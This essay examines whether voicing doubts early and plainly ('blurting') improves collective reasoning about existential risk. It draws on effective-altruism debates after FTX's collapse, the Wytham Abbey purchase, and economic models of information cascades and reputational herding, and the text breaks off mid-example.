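# Blurting: does saying what you think early and bluntly improve collective reasoning about existential risk?

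## What is blurting, and what is it supposed to improve?

In debates about existential risk, blurting means saying a doubt, objection or view sincerely and plainly, soon after having it and while still unsure it is right. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for instance from an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Rob Bensinger introduced this use of the word in November 2022, writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people.

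In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, told Mounk that it starts with a person looking at the big problems in the world and asking how to do the most good about them with their time or money. Some of those who ask end up supporting health charities or campaigns against factory farming. Others settle on existential risk, and the movement has become a main source of money and people for that work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a team for global catastrophic risks. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog set out to explain that team's grants for AI work to puzzled readers. Much of the movement's arguing happens on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where anyone can read the posts and users vote posts and comments up or down.

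FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran, had collapsed by mid-November 2022, when Massa, Irrera and Miller (2022) reviewed his earlier statements in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison spoke about red flags*. Bankman-Fried had often said in public that effective altruism was a big reason for what he did, as a commenter pointed out in reply to West in *Ben_West’s Quick takes*. After the collapse, members of the movement searched their memories for warning signs, which prompted Bensinger to write *EA should blurt* (2022).

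### What counts as blurting

The main example of blurting in Bensinger's post is "wait, that doesn't currently make sense to me, what about objection X?" It has the three features that define blurting.

Blurting happens early, before the speaker has searched the archives for an existing answer or worked out whether someone in their position may raise the point. It is plain enough that the listener hears the doubt itself and doesn't have to guess what lies behind it. It is also sincere, even though the speaker is unsure. Bensinger had in mind people who voice a "tiny note of dissonance" while fully expecting that a good reply exists. Neither a devil's advocate, who argues a side without believing it, nor a critic who spends three months confirming an error before publishing the proof is blurting.

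One commenter on *EA should blurt* prefaced an opinion on how the movement distributes its money with a note that the comment was in the spirit of blurting, pointed at something real, and might be wrong in every detail. Another commenter extended the word to the private habit of registering one's immediate reaction to a claim before more elaborate reasoning changes it. That habit may well help the person who has it, but a group can only use what somebody says aloud. Bensinger placed blurting between two other steps for that reason. Someone has to notice that something is off, then say so, and then other people have to pass the remark on to those who could use it. If any of these steps fails, the group doesn't learn of the problem, and advice to blurt bears directly on the second step.

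Four other kinds of behaviour look similar from a distance.

Blurting doesn't require rudeness. A reader who tells an author that only a fool could have written the essay is being blunt, but the author still doesn't know which step the reader rejects. "I don't follow your third step" identifies the step without insulting anyone.

Blurting requires more than not lying. The post *Selective truth telling concerns about EA leadership* describes a guest on a show who talked about the best jobs for doing good. According to the post, the movement's real answer was work on AI safety and biological risks, other things being equal. The guest barely mentioned biological risks and left out AI altogether. A listener could have found every sentence true and still come away with a false picture. Such statements are usually called filtered evidence. They are true, but they mislead because people voice those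 on one side more readily than those on the other. Bensinger's example was a person who will say X when they believe X but stays quiet when they believe the opposite.

Campaigners choose their words to bring about an outcome they want. Marchers who chant a slogan outside an AI company's office may believe every word of it, but they agreed on the wording in advance for its effect. A marcher is blurting if she tells a journalist that she has doubts about the slogan.

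The definition of blurting doesn't cover leaking, which means disclosing information that other people entrusted to you. An engineer who says at a meeting that the company's safety test looks too easy is giving her own opinion, but she is leaking if she sends the confidential test results to a newspaper.

### Doubting someone who knows more

The hard cases for blurting involve a difference in status. Suppose a newcomer to AI safety research reads an argument that a respected researcher accepts, and the third step looks wrong to her. Her impression before she learns what anyone else thinks is her private signal. Based on that signal alone, she puts the chance that the argument holds at 30 per cent. That figure is her inside view, which is what she concludes from her own reasoning before adjusting for other people's opinions.

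Then she recalls that the researcher has worked on the question for ten years and puts the chance at 90 per cent. If she gives his figure three times the weight of her own, she arrives at

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 90 = 75 per cent.

This is her all-things-considered view, which is what she believes after also giving weight to other people's opinions. Deference means adopting a view because people you trust hold it. In the example she defers a good deal, but she would have deferred completely if she had adopted the 90.

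She can consistently act on the 75 and still tell the researcher that her own number is 30 because the third step looks wrong to her. If she announces only the 75, her colleagues will not learn that anyone doubted the third step. They may also count her 75 as a second opinion in the argument's favour, although it is mostly based on the researcher's opinion.

Bensinger's post grew out of a conversation with Peter Hartree. Bensinger had said that a particular argument by the investor Peter Thiel did not seem to follow. Hartree answered that Thiel's track record was good enough that one should be very reluctant to assume a mistake, and should look for a more valid argument Thiel could have meant. People in the movement call this steel-manning, which means building the best version of an opponent's argument before responding to it. Bensinger was willing to try it as an exercise, but he objected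 to making it a condition of speaking. He wanted to state his objection at once and then hear the counter-arguments. Neither man disputed that Thiel's record was evidence, but they differed over what a person should do with an inside view before taking the evidence of other people's opinions into account.

### Colleagues and the public

People blurt in two settings. In the first, they talk with colleagues working on the same problem, such as researchers in a meeting, grant-makers going over an application, or regular users of the Forum. In the second, they address voters, journalists, legislators and officials, most of whom will never work on the problem but have to decide how much attention it deserves. The intended audience distinguishes the two settings. A Forum post usually belongs to the first even though anyone can read it, because its author is usually writing for people who know the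 background and can reply within the hour.

A finding about one setting may not hold in the other. Colleagues share a vocabulary and habits of arguing, so they understand a half-formed objection roughly as the speaker meant it. *I want to distinguish between “harming the discourse” and “harming my faction in a marketing war.”* describes how, as an audience grows, its average member is less committed to such habits and the speaker can get less across. This raises the risk that the speaker will be misheard, and that the speaker or the policy they favour will be damaged as a result. The writer therefore becomes more reticent as the audience grows.

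Colleagues can also answer. If the newcomer doubts the third step because of a misreading, the researcher can explain that in a minute. A television viewer who hears a scientist wonder aloud whether a technology will kill everyone cannot ask what she meant, and may never see the correction. Someone blurting among colleagues is also often the least informed person in the room, whereas someone speaking to the public is usually an expert whose listeners lack the means to check what they hear.

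Strangers also have to judge a speaker's motives, which colleagues often know already. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of the work, and more than a hundred million people read it within a day. Goertzel (2026) at first took the story more or less at face value. After looking into Coxon's background, he argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that the resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy, though he granted that the fear behind it seemed heartfelt. Goertzel is a hostile critic and his reading may be unfair, but public speakers have to expect that some of their audience will discuss why they spoke, as he did, rather than whether they were right.

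The same people can be frank with colleagues and guarded in public. A commenter on *AI 35 responsible scaling policies* recalled often hearing from effective altruists in AI governance that the pragmatists among them supported strong regulation but were "just not allowed to say it", and would support it publicly when the time was right. The commenter had come to think this story was wrong, or at least oversold. If it was true, the pragmatists could have been candid at work while legislators who might have acted on their views did not know what they thought.

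An experiment in which five people pool what they know is evidence about research groups, but at best weak evidence about how voters respond to the news. Surveys of how readers react to frightening headlines are equally weak evidence about what a junior researcher should say at work.

### What better reasoning would look like

"Improves collective reasoning" is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean at least four things that an observer might check.

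Blurting is supposed to help a group correct mistakes sooner. The relevant measure is the time from when someone first notices a mistake to when the group corrects it. That time includes three delays: before the person speaks, before the remark reaches people who can act on it, and before they act. Blurting removes the first delay but doesn't necessarily shorten the others, so a group that hears doubts promptly and ignores them gains nothing by this measure.

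Blurting is supposed to make a group's estimates more accurate. Forecasters commonly score a probability by squaring its distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and the average over many questions shows whether a group has become more accurate. Bensinger complained that groups count the same evidence two or three times, which spoils their estimates. If three people say 80 per cent and two of them got the figure from the first, the group has a single judgement that looks like three. A forecast of extinction that came true could never be scored, because nobody would be alive to do it. Testing the claim therefore means using questions that resolve sooner and hoping that skill at those carries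 over to existential risk.

Blurting is supposed to widen the range of hypotheses a field considers. Bensinger wanted people working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) to go off in "dozens of strange directions" instead of repeating each other's claims, as he saw them doing. An observer could measure this range by counting the distinct explanations or approaches that somebody in the field is seriously pursuing and that an informed person still thinks worth checking after hearing the obvious reply. Without the second condition, a group could score well by producing a lot of nonsense.

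**Outsiders who know what experts believe.** This one applies to the public setting, while the other three apply mainly to talk among colleagues. To check it, one can ask experts in confidence what they think, ask officials or voters what they suppose the experts think, and compare the answers. In 2026 Bensinger proposed a related test for an AI company's statements. One averages the company's statements about risk, weighting each by how visible the company tried to make it, and judges whether the result is adequate for "informing the uninformed". By that test, an alarming number that an executive gives once, in reply to an interviewer, counts for much less than a warning on the front page of the company's website.

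Blurting might improve a group's reasoning on one measure and worsen it on another. Twenty hasty objections might expose a real error within a day but also make the group's average forecast less accurate. Judgments about blurting also depend on what the group is compared with. In 2022 Bensinger said that effective altruism had a problem relative to its goals and to what was possible, but he left open whether it did worse than the average intellectual community. Assessing his claim means comparing a group that blurts with the same group when it does not.

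### From one movement to society

By 11 November 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), including MacAskill, had announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they were leaving FTX's philanthropic fund. Bensinger published his post on 22 November. Within two weeks, Forum users were linking to it in discussions that weren't about cryptocurrency, including one about a challenge to companies that build advanced AI and another about why a leading organisation in the movement had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford. In April 2023, a post about why machine-learning researchers disagree over existential risk also linked to it.

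In 2026 Bensinger made a broader claim on X, while answering a question about what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. He wrote that society depends on people blurting out their views fairly regularly, or on their having agendas simple enough for others to understand. He was criticising specialists who, he thought, adjust how they present their opinions on AI for strategic reasons. The post started an argument about whether he had described those specialists fairly, and Bensinger later called its wording sloppy and restated his criticism at length.

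The later claim changes the speaker and the meaning of "early", as well as the size of the group. In 2022, Bensinger often had in mind a newcomer with a naive objection to something a leader had said. In 2026, he had in mind an expert who had held an opinion for years and owed it to people outside the field to share it. A newcomer who speaks early does so before knowing whether the thought is any good, while an expert does so before it is politically convenient.

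## What are the arguments for blurting and for waiting?

In November 2022, while effective altruists were arguing about what they should have noticed at FTX, two of them gave seemingly opposite advice about when to speak. Bensinger wanted people to voice small doubts immediately. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained why he would hold back most of his views on the collapse for weeks or months. Both were writing for other members of the movement, but Karnofsky also had in mind that journalists would read whatever he wrote.

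### The case for speaking at once

Bensinger doubted that searching Bankman-Fried's past for warning signs would help members spot the next person like him. People who already distrust a man see a warning in every odd thing he has said. Before they distrust him, the same remark is only an argument that doesn't quite follow, from someone they admire. People who plan to speak up when they see a red flag will therefore tend to speak late.

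Stuart Buck, commenting on *EA should blurt*, described a case that fits this only in part, because he did recognise a warning sign beforehand. For more than a year he couldn't understand why Bankman-Fried had hired, as chief regulatory officer, a lawyer whose record seemed to Buck to disqualify him. He didn't work up the courage to hint at this until the summer of 2022, when he linked to a news story about the lawyer. He later spelled the point out, then deleted what he had written because a few downvotes made him nervous. Another reader checked the surviving comments and found no mention of the lawyer. Buck's hint was no use to people who didn't already share his suspicion.

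Bensinger also claimed that catching a dishonest person mostly takes the same habit as correcting an honest one. He asked readers to imagine that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, has said something that doesn't make sense. A listener with the right habit notices, trusts Yudkowsky's judgement on that subject slightly less, and asks him about it, without having to think he is lying. Bensinger granted that people must also remember that some of those around them lie, or they will keep noticing odd facts without ever concluding that someone is dishonest. But he had never heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried, and he thought most members hadn't either, so they had not had the chance to explain them away.

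Small doubts matter because they add up, provided that people pool them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a respected financier is dishonest, and seven people have each noticed a different oddity that is twice as likely in a dishonest financier as in an honest one. Each oddity doubles the odds of dishonesty, which start at 1 to 99. Someone who knows of only one oddity reaches odds of 2 to 99, or about 2 per cent, and sensibly does nothing. Someone who hears all seven reaches odds of 128 to 99, or about 56 per cent. This calculation assumes that the oddities are independent, so if all seven come from one rumour, they should count only once.

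A community that objects only when it suspects bad faith also makes every objection sound like an accusation. Bensinger, for example, hesitated to explain his view to Hartree because he feared Hartree would think he was hinting that Thiel was a bad actor. He thought such hesitation harmed ordinary work more than it harmed the detection of fraud.

Bensinger conceded that the movement's leaders were usually right, and that newcomers would struggle to find an objection nobody had considered. But he argued that people who hold back a nagging objection never learn why it fails, which leaves a permanent gap in their understanding. Keeping quiet may be sensible for the individual, who avoids looking stupid, even when it harms the group. He also noted that noticing an apparent mistake is much easier than reconstructing a respected person's reasons, and that voicing the objection is a good way to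 test the reconstruction.

This argument shows that the doubter should ask somebody, but not that she should ask in public, since a private message to the author could fill the same gap and take up only one person's time. Asking in public has an advantage if other readers share the doubt or know something the author doesn't.

Bensinger also credited much of the movement's accuracy to people who had blurted out objections to claims that others found obvious. He thought that newcomers who adopted the movement's conclusions without this habit would drift away from the truth, because nobody would find the conclusions that were wrong to begin with. The danger seemed especially serious to him because the movement did not yet have a plan for saving the world that it could simply carry out. He gave no examples from the movement's history. Its founders also published long, careful comparisons of charities,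 which may have done as much for its accuracy as blurting did.

### What objections cost the people who read them

One commenter agreed with Bensinger that the movement had become too quiet, but thought he had overlooked the real problem that led people to hold back. In the commenter's view, most first impressions are wrong, and somebody has usually thought for longer about the questions the movement cares about most. If everyone voices their first impression, readers have to work harder to find the good ones. A writer who has spent a month checking a result is also rewarded less, because her post competes for attention with remarks that took a minute. People with considered views show their irritation, others learn to stay quiet, and eventually nobody points out even obvious problems.

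The strength of this objection depends on how long naive objections take to read, how often they are right, and how much a right one is worth. Suppose 1 in 20 is right and each takes 10 minutes to read. A reader then spends an average of 200 minutes for every right objection, so a right one must be worth more than 200 minutes of the reader's time. In general, this threshold is *c/p*, where *c* is the time it takes to read an objection and *p* is the chance that it is right. If only 1 in 100 is right, the threshold rises to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. If 1 in 20 is right but people ask their question in a form that takes one minute to read, it falls to 20 minutes.

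Some objections are easily worth the time people spend on them. If 300 people each spend 200 minutes on an objection, that is 1,000 hours, or £50,000 at £50 an hour. An objection that stops a charity from wasting £1 million is worth 20 times that, but one that corrects a footnote isn't worth the time.

The calculation so far assigns no value to the 19 wrong objections, although Bensinger thought that people learn from having theirs answered. If that learning makes each wrong objection worth 5 minutes, the threshold drops to (10 − 0.95 × 5) / 0.05 = 105 minutes. If every objection also takes 5 minutes of attention away from careful work, the threshold goes back up to 205 minutes. Nobody in the discussion offered real figures for any of this.

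Bensinger answered that the Forum already had votes, moderators who picked out the best posts, and topic filters to help readers sort good content from bad. He had a hard time imagining a better place for beginners' questions, and asked what specific signal people were afraid of losing. He also suggested that writers say at the top of a comment how sure they are.

Voting could save readers a lot of time. If 100 people follow a topic with 20 objections, and each objection takes ten minutes to read, they spend 20,000 minutes reading everything. If ten early readers instead read all 20 and vote, and the other 90 read only the two with the most votes, the total is 2,000 + 1,800 = 3,800 minutes.

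The saving is worthwhile only if the right objection ends up in the top two, and two people who commented on Bensinger's post had reason to doubt that it would. One, a newcomer to the Forum, complained that almost every critical post got many upvotes whether or not it was valid, while criticism of the criticism got few. The newcomer acknowledged that they might have missed posts that users had voted down. Buck, by contrast, deleted a warning because of a few downvotes, and the warning turned out to be well founded. These are two people's impressions, but if both are accurate, voters sometimes favored critics too much and sometimes penalized them too heavily, and the votes did not track who was right in either case.

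The commenter who raised the problem of noise also doubted that blurting would have helped with FTX. Bankman-Fried's main competitor, one of the best-informed people in the business, was the person who exposed him. The commenter wanted the movement to assume that it couldn't predict the next scandal and to work on good accounting, protection for charities whose funder collapses, and perhaps more open records. Bensinger agreed that discovering the fraud would have been hard, but asked why people had held back reports about the early history of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, for years. Those reports could have made people warier of him even without revealing any fraud. Accounting rules protect a charity even when nobody suspects the donor, whereas blurting could only have spread what somebody already knew.

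### Karnofsky's reasons for waiting

Karnofsky said he preferred "cold takes" to hot ones. He wanted to postpone reflection on what had gone wrong at FTX and what the movement should learn from it, but he would go on speaking about anything urgent that people needed to act on. Some members were calling for leaders to discuss FTX quickly, so as a compromise he quickly published an explanation of why he preferred to wait. He didn't ask anyone to copy him, and he didn't want the Forum to go quiet, which he wrote would be very weird.

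He expected his later thoughts to be better. His quick reactions to news tended not to hold up, because many were emotional and some overcorrected for his earlier beliefs. Waiting would also let him learn more facts and hear more arguments from other people. When he had to form an opinion fast, he looked for people who had thought about the matter longer and decided which of them to trust. With more time, he could develop a view that he could defend on his own.

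That last point is in tension with Bensinger's. Bensinger feared that people who wait will defer, because they use the time to find out what respected figures think, whereas Karnofsky found that he deferred when he hurried. Both may be right about different people. A newcomer who doubts a step in an argument she has just read hasn't asked anyone about it yet, so her first thought is her own. A busy executive who needs an opinion about an unfamiliar fraud by this afternoon will probably adopt someone else's.

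Karnofsky also thought that waiting would do less harm, because an unusual number of strangers were reading about FTX and many of them would lose interest within months. Some wanted a juicy story, and others were trying to hurt the movement with accusations that might stick even after being refuted. He thought publicity should count for something, since many people who could help with important causes don't have time to look into everything and rely on first impressions. But he warned that people who care too much about publicity can become slippery, and that dishonesty usually backfires.

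More surprisingly, Karnofsky expected to be more honest if he waited. A writer who is short of time and afraid of hostile readers will be less candid. With more time, he can find wording that states his real opinion and does little damage, and he can check that he stands behind it. This is plausible if the writer uses the time that way. Another writer might show the draft to colleagues and lawyers until nothing uncomfortable remained, and readers would have trouble telling which had happened. Karnofsky did publish his reflections later, as he had said he would.

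### Where the two positions conflict

When FTX collapsed, a member could have followed both Bensinger's advice and Karnofsky's, because Bensinger's typical remark is a question and Karnofsky was holding back verdicts. The member could have asked that day who had known about Alameda's early troubles, and waited until spring to say who was to blame.

The conflict between blurting and waiting arises again when someone has to answer a question. A question helps the asker only if someone with the facts replies, and that person is often a leader who would rather wait. If the reply takes three months, the asker may not bother to ask again. Leaders could shorten the delay by giving the facts first and their judgements later. The date of a decision, the sum involved and the names of those who made it don't need much reflection, though the lessons may.

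Rank matters for opinions too, because a leader's half-formed view reaches more people than a newcomer's, and people inclined to defer will adopt it before the leader has finished thinking. Bensinger's complaint about deference is therefore a reason for leaders to hold some opinions back, at least until others have given theirs. One commenter in the later discussion of Wytham Abbey favoured plain speech in general, but would still give some weight to care over how, when and whether to speak: about 5 per cent for someone early in a career, and about 20 per cent for someone in a high-stakes position whose words many people scrutinise. The figures are guesses, but many people on both sides could accept that the second person should take more care than the first.

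Relative outsiders have the most freedom to blurt. One commented on Bensinger's post that blurting was easier without an employer in the movement or hopes of a grant, but that an outsider also knows less and is more likely to say something stupid. The commenter suspected that a well-informed outsider, asked a year earlier what could go badly wrong for effective altruism, would have listed the loss of a very large donor and a scandal around a leading figure, and would have thought both more likely than insiders did. The commenter admitted that this suspicion might come from hindsight and could no longer be tested.

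The two men differ more in timing than in temperament. Before anyone suspects a problem, few strangers are reading, and raising a correct doubt can still change what happens. After a collapse, the audience is large and partly hostile, and most of the lessons can wait. Although Bensinger wrote during the crisis, he was recommending a habit for the quiet years before the next one. But people in those years don't know a crisis is coming, so they have to raise their doubts without any sense that doing so matters much.

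A person who prefers to wait can still get some of the benefit of blurting by privately noting an immediate reaction before reasoning further, as one commenter on *EA should blurt* did. Comparing a claim with what one already believes is quick. Picturing the world in which the claim would be true takes longer, and a person doing so can remember selectively or stop at a comfortable answer. Someone prone to conform will conform during this slower stage. If she has already noted "huh", she can't later persuade herself that she agreed all along. The commenter compared the habit to writing down predictions in advance, and thought that refusing to reason past the first reaction was just as unwise as failing to note it.

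A newcomer might give an argument a 30 per cent chance of holding, then move to 75 after learning that a respected researcher put it at 90. If she wrote down her first estimate, she can still tell her colleagues a month later that she started at 30 and went up 45 points because of him. Without the note, she may well remember starting at 60. With it, her colleagues still get her own judgement, though a month late.

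### A question about a country house

On 6 December 2022, less than a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, a Forum user posted a question titled *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*. CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum and the movement's main conferences. The user had seen a critic's tweet about the house the morning before and felt "shocked, angry and upset at first". He asked why the purchase was a good use of money, what calculation supported it, and why nobody had announced it. The *New Yorker* had mentioned the house in August, but he had read the article without noticing the mention. He was blurting in the full sense, since he wrote plainly, within about a day of seeing the tweet, and without knowing what the buyers would say.

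Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had developed the project and raised the money, corrected a mistake in the question. He explained that the buyer was Effective Ventures, a legal entity that housed several projects and had once been called the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wanted a place for workshops near Oxford and had visited three large houses, priced at roughly £6 million, £9 million and just under £15 million. He chose the most expensive because it had bigger common rooms and the other two needed years of work. He estimated that owning it would cost somewhere between moderately less and slightly more than renting venues.

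Claire Zabel, who had assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy, then disclosed that her organisation had paid for most of the purchase. It committed the money in November 2021, when funds seemed plentiful and her team was experimenting with approving ready-to-go projects by default. Because the charity could resell the house, her team had estimated the net cost in the low millions of dollars. She regretted that the discussions had not focused more on how the purchase would reflect on the wider movement. *Thoughts on Wytham Abbey*, a later survey of the criticism, recommended that readers go to these two replies for the facts.

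Zabel also mentioned that she sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that received the grant. The original question had not touched on this. When a user asked whether she had held both roles, she confirmed it and added that large funders commonly serve on the boards of organisations they support, that the leaders of both bodies knew, and that she wasn't paid for the board work. This didn't satisfy a commenter with 12 years in nonprofits and experience of at least 200 funding bids. He was astounded that one person could be on both sides of a transaction worth more than £10 million, and asked whether a colleague couldn't have assessed it instead. Another commenter found the arrangement defensible but thought the organisations should have disclosed it at the start.

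People in the thread also disagreed about money. Bensinger cited an estimate that the house would lose $1–3 million on resale. A sceptic replied to Zabel that the price of such an unusual house would depend on who happened to be looking for one, and could be far lower than expected. Effective Ventures eventually sold it for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). In *Guy Raveh's quick takes*, Raveh put the loss at about £9 million and contrasted this with assurances in 2022 that the house was an investment. One person who replied to Raveh blamed a hurry to escape the bad publicity, which would mean that the public criticism added to the loss. Another pointed out that the house had been on the market for 18 months.

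The asker later added a note to his post saying that he had written it quickly and judged things prematurely, that he regretted not contacting Effective Ventures first, and that he no longer held a strong opinion on the purchase. In *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* he explained that his main concern had been that a decision on this scale didn't embody the movement's values, rather than the publicity. A private inquiry might have got him Cotton-Barratt's reasons with less anger on all sides, but it would have been less likely to reach the commenter who questioned Zabel's double role or the one who doubted the resale price. Karnofsky's concern about giving hostile readers material hardly applied here, because a hostile critic had already spread the story.

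We can't credit the question with saving any money. Effective Ventures had completed the purchase in April 2022, eight months before he asked, and the Open Philanthropy official who later recommended selling said that cost-effectiveness had weighed more heavily than publicity. Objections could have changed the decision only before the buyers made it. Cotton-Barratt had planned to announce the project when it was ready to take applications for events, and Bensinger argued in the thread that members needn't publicly debate every investment of this size. Some people outside the project heard about it in advance, and one recalled thinking that a retreat centre near Oxford sounded like a very good idea, but he hadn't known the price.

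## What do models of group learning say about speaking early?

Suppose a charity asks 15 advisers in turn whether to buy a country house. Each adviser has studied the plan alone and formed an impression that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier advisers' verdicts but not their reasons. All are honest and want only to give the right answer.

Such a group can waste most of what its members know, as Banerjee showed in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

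### How a cascade starts

The first adviser has only her own impression, so she reports it. Say she answers "buy". If the second adviser also liked the plan, he answers "buy" too. If he didn't, his impression and hers cancel out, and he answers "don't buy", assuming people follow their own impression when the evidence is tied. Either way, his answer reveals his own impression.

If the first two advisers disagree, their answers cancel out and the third relies on her own impression. If both said "buy", a third adviser who dislikes the plan has two impressions against her one, and sensibly answers "buy". She would have said the same if she had liked the plan, so the fourth adviser learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each person follows those before them and their private impressions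 never reach the group.

Whether the cascade is right depends on the first pair who agree. If *p* is the chance that one impression is right, both members of a pair are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². Pairs who disagree drop out of the calculation. The chance that the cascade is right is therefore

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) = (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 80 per cent.

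On average the cascade begins after 3.6 answers, so about 11 of the 15 advisers add no information. If all 15 had written down their impressions before hearing anyone else's, and the charity had followed the majority, it would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. With only five such notes, it would have been right 79 per cent of the time, almost as often as if it had asked any number of people in turn.

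The result depends on what people do in a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that they toss a coin, which lowers the figure from 80 to 71 per cent because the third adviser can't tell whether the second agreed with the first or tossed a coin. A little overconfidence can therefore help a group. Someone who overrates his own impression will follow it in a tie, so later speakers can work out what it was (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*).

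Banerjee gave an extreme example with two restaurants, A and B. At the outset, A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. All the others follow her. If she had gone to B, the third diner would have learned what she knew, and everyone after that would have chosen B. Her choice was reasonable for her, but it left the people behind her worse off.

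Status makes cascades worse. If the first adviser is known to be even slightly better than the rest, everyone after her will defer to her, whatever they think themselves. The group is then right only as often as she is, about 67 per cent of the time. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the senior judges.

### What a late speaker can still add

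When the third adviser says "buy", she is honestly reporting her all-things-considered view. Having heard two people in favour, she puts the chance that buying is right at 67 per cent, despite her doubt. To blurt usefully, she should also report her private signal, which is what she thought before hearing the others. If she says "I'd buy, but before I heard you two I thought the running costs looked too high", the fourth adviser has three impressions to work with instead of two.

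In this model, a speaker has no reason to speak early. She has to form her impression before hearing the others, but she can share it last as well as first. Giving an early verdict without the impression it is based on can even do harm, since two such verdicts are enough to start a cascade.

Speaking up late works because cascades are fragile. If a thousand people say "buy" after the first two did, anyone who thinks about it knows that only the first two answers carried any information. One person who openly states a doubt reduces the net evidence for buying from two impressions to one. The next person whose own impression is against buying then faces a tie, so she follows her own impression and the cascade ends.

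A precise all-things-considered view can also reveal the private signal. After two favourable answers, the third adviser would put the chance that buying is right at 89 per cent if she liked the plan and at 67 per cent if she didn't. Anyone who heard the earlier answers could work out her impression from her figure. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note more generally that cascades don't arise when every small change in a person's private information changes what that person does. But people rarely report figures this exact, and their listeners rarely know how much weight they gave each person's view.

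People in a conversation also exchange opinions repeatedly, which adds a different error. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey by Zollman, a philosopher who studies how communities learn, describes a common type of model in which people repeatedly average their opinion with their neighbours'. They count the same opinions many times, and they give the most weight to well-connected people. Suppose nine people each talk only to one leader, and all ten give equal weight to everyone they hear, including themselves. They eventually agree on a figure that gives the leader's first opinion a weight of 36 per cent and each of the others' 7 per cent. Those weights are appropriate only if the leader's judgement is about five times as informative as anyone else's.

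### When one side speaks more

The charity's advisers all answered because somebody asked them. In most debates people choose whether to speak, and when people on one side are more willing to, listeners get filtered evidence.

Suppose that 40 of 100 experts are worried about a technology and 60 are not. If 25 per cent of the worried experts speak up and 75 per cent of the others do, the public hears from 10 worried experts and 45 unworried ones, so only 18 per cent of the experts it hears from are worried. If the rates are reversed and the experts' opinions stay the same, the public hears from 30 worried experts and 15 unworried ones, so 67 per cent are worried.

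Listeners can undo the distortion if they know how readily each side speaks:

worried experts / unworried experts = (10 / 45) × (75 / 25) = 2 / 3,

which gives 40 to 60. They don't need both rates, only the ratio between them. Without it, they can do very little. A listener who knows that there are 100 experts and that 45 have stayed silent can't tell whether none or all of the silent ones are worried. The true number could be anything from 10 to 55.

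Blurting corrects the public's impression of expert opinion if both sides do it, but if only one side does, it can distort an impression that was accurate. Suppose that at first 25 per cent of each group speaks, so the public hears from 10 worried experts and 15 unworried ones, which gives the correct worried share of 40 per cent. If 75 per cent of the worried experts then speak, but still only 25 per cent of the others, the worried share of those speaking rises to 67 per cent. The public now knows what more of the experts think, but has a less accurate idea of how many are worried. Someone who wants to inform the public about expert opinion therefore has to get the unworried experts to speak as well.

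### Looking able and looking honest

People speak at different rates partly because speaking affects what others think of them. Among colleagues, they may fear looking incompetent.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explained why a manager might copy another manager's investment while privately thinking it a bad one. In the paper's model, some managers are able and some aren't, and employers can't tell which. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), set out the key assumption that able managers each see a piece of the same truth while the others see unrelated noise, so able managers tend to agree. If two managers make the same investment and it fails, their employers may conclude that bad luck would have misled able managers too. A manager who chose a different investment and failed would have nobody to share the blame with.

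Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that managers in this model can herd even without the assumption that able managers' signals are more alike than other managers' signals. A person who wants to look well informed has a reason to say what already seems likely to be true, so a newcomer with an unusual doubt has a reason to keep it to herself.

*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) examines whether a chair can solve this by choosing who speaks first. It models committees whose members speak openly and want to appear well informed. Members may suppress what they know whatever the order, and even a better order never gets all their information out. The Sanhedrin's rule, under which senior members speak last, isn't always the best one, and a committee of abler people can herd more and decide worse. For example, a senior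 member who speaks last may know the most, but if several colleagues have already agreed, she risks her reputation by contradicting them.

A thesis, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, compares three rules for when two experts speak, where the experts differ in ability and care only about their careers. Hearing the senior expert first generally worked better than hearing the junior one first, but letting the experts decide when to speak worked best. This supports letting people speak when they have something to say, though a result for two people may not hold in a meeting of twenty.

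Officials and the public may doubt an adviser's motives as well as her ability. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asked what an honest adviser does when her listener suspects she might be biased. Suppose an official asks whether a technology needs strict controls. The adviser's evidence points the right way 80 per cent of the time. The official thinks she is 90 per cent likely to be honest and 10 per cent likely to be a zealot who would recommend controls whatever the evidence.

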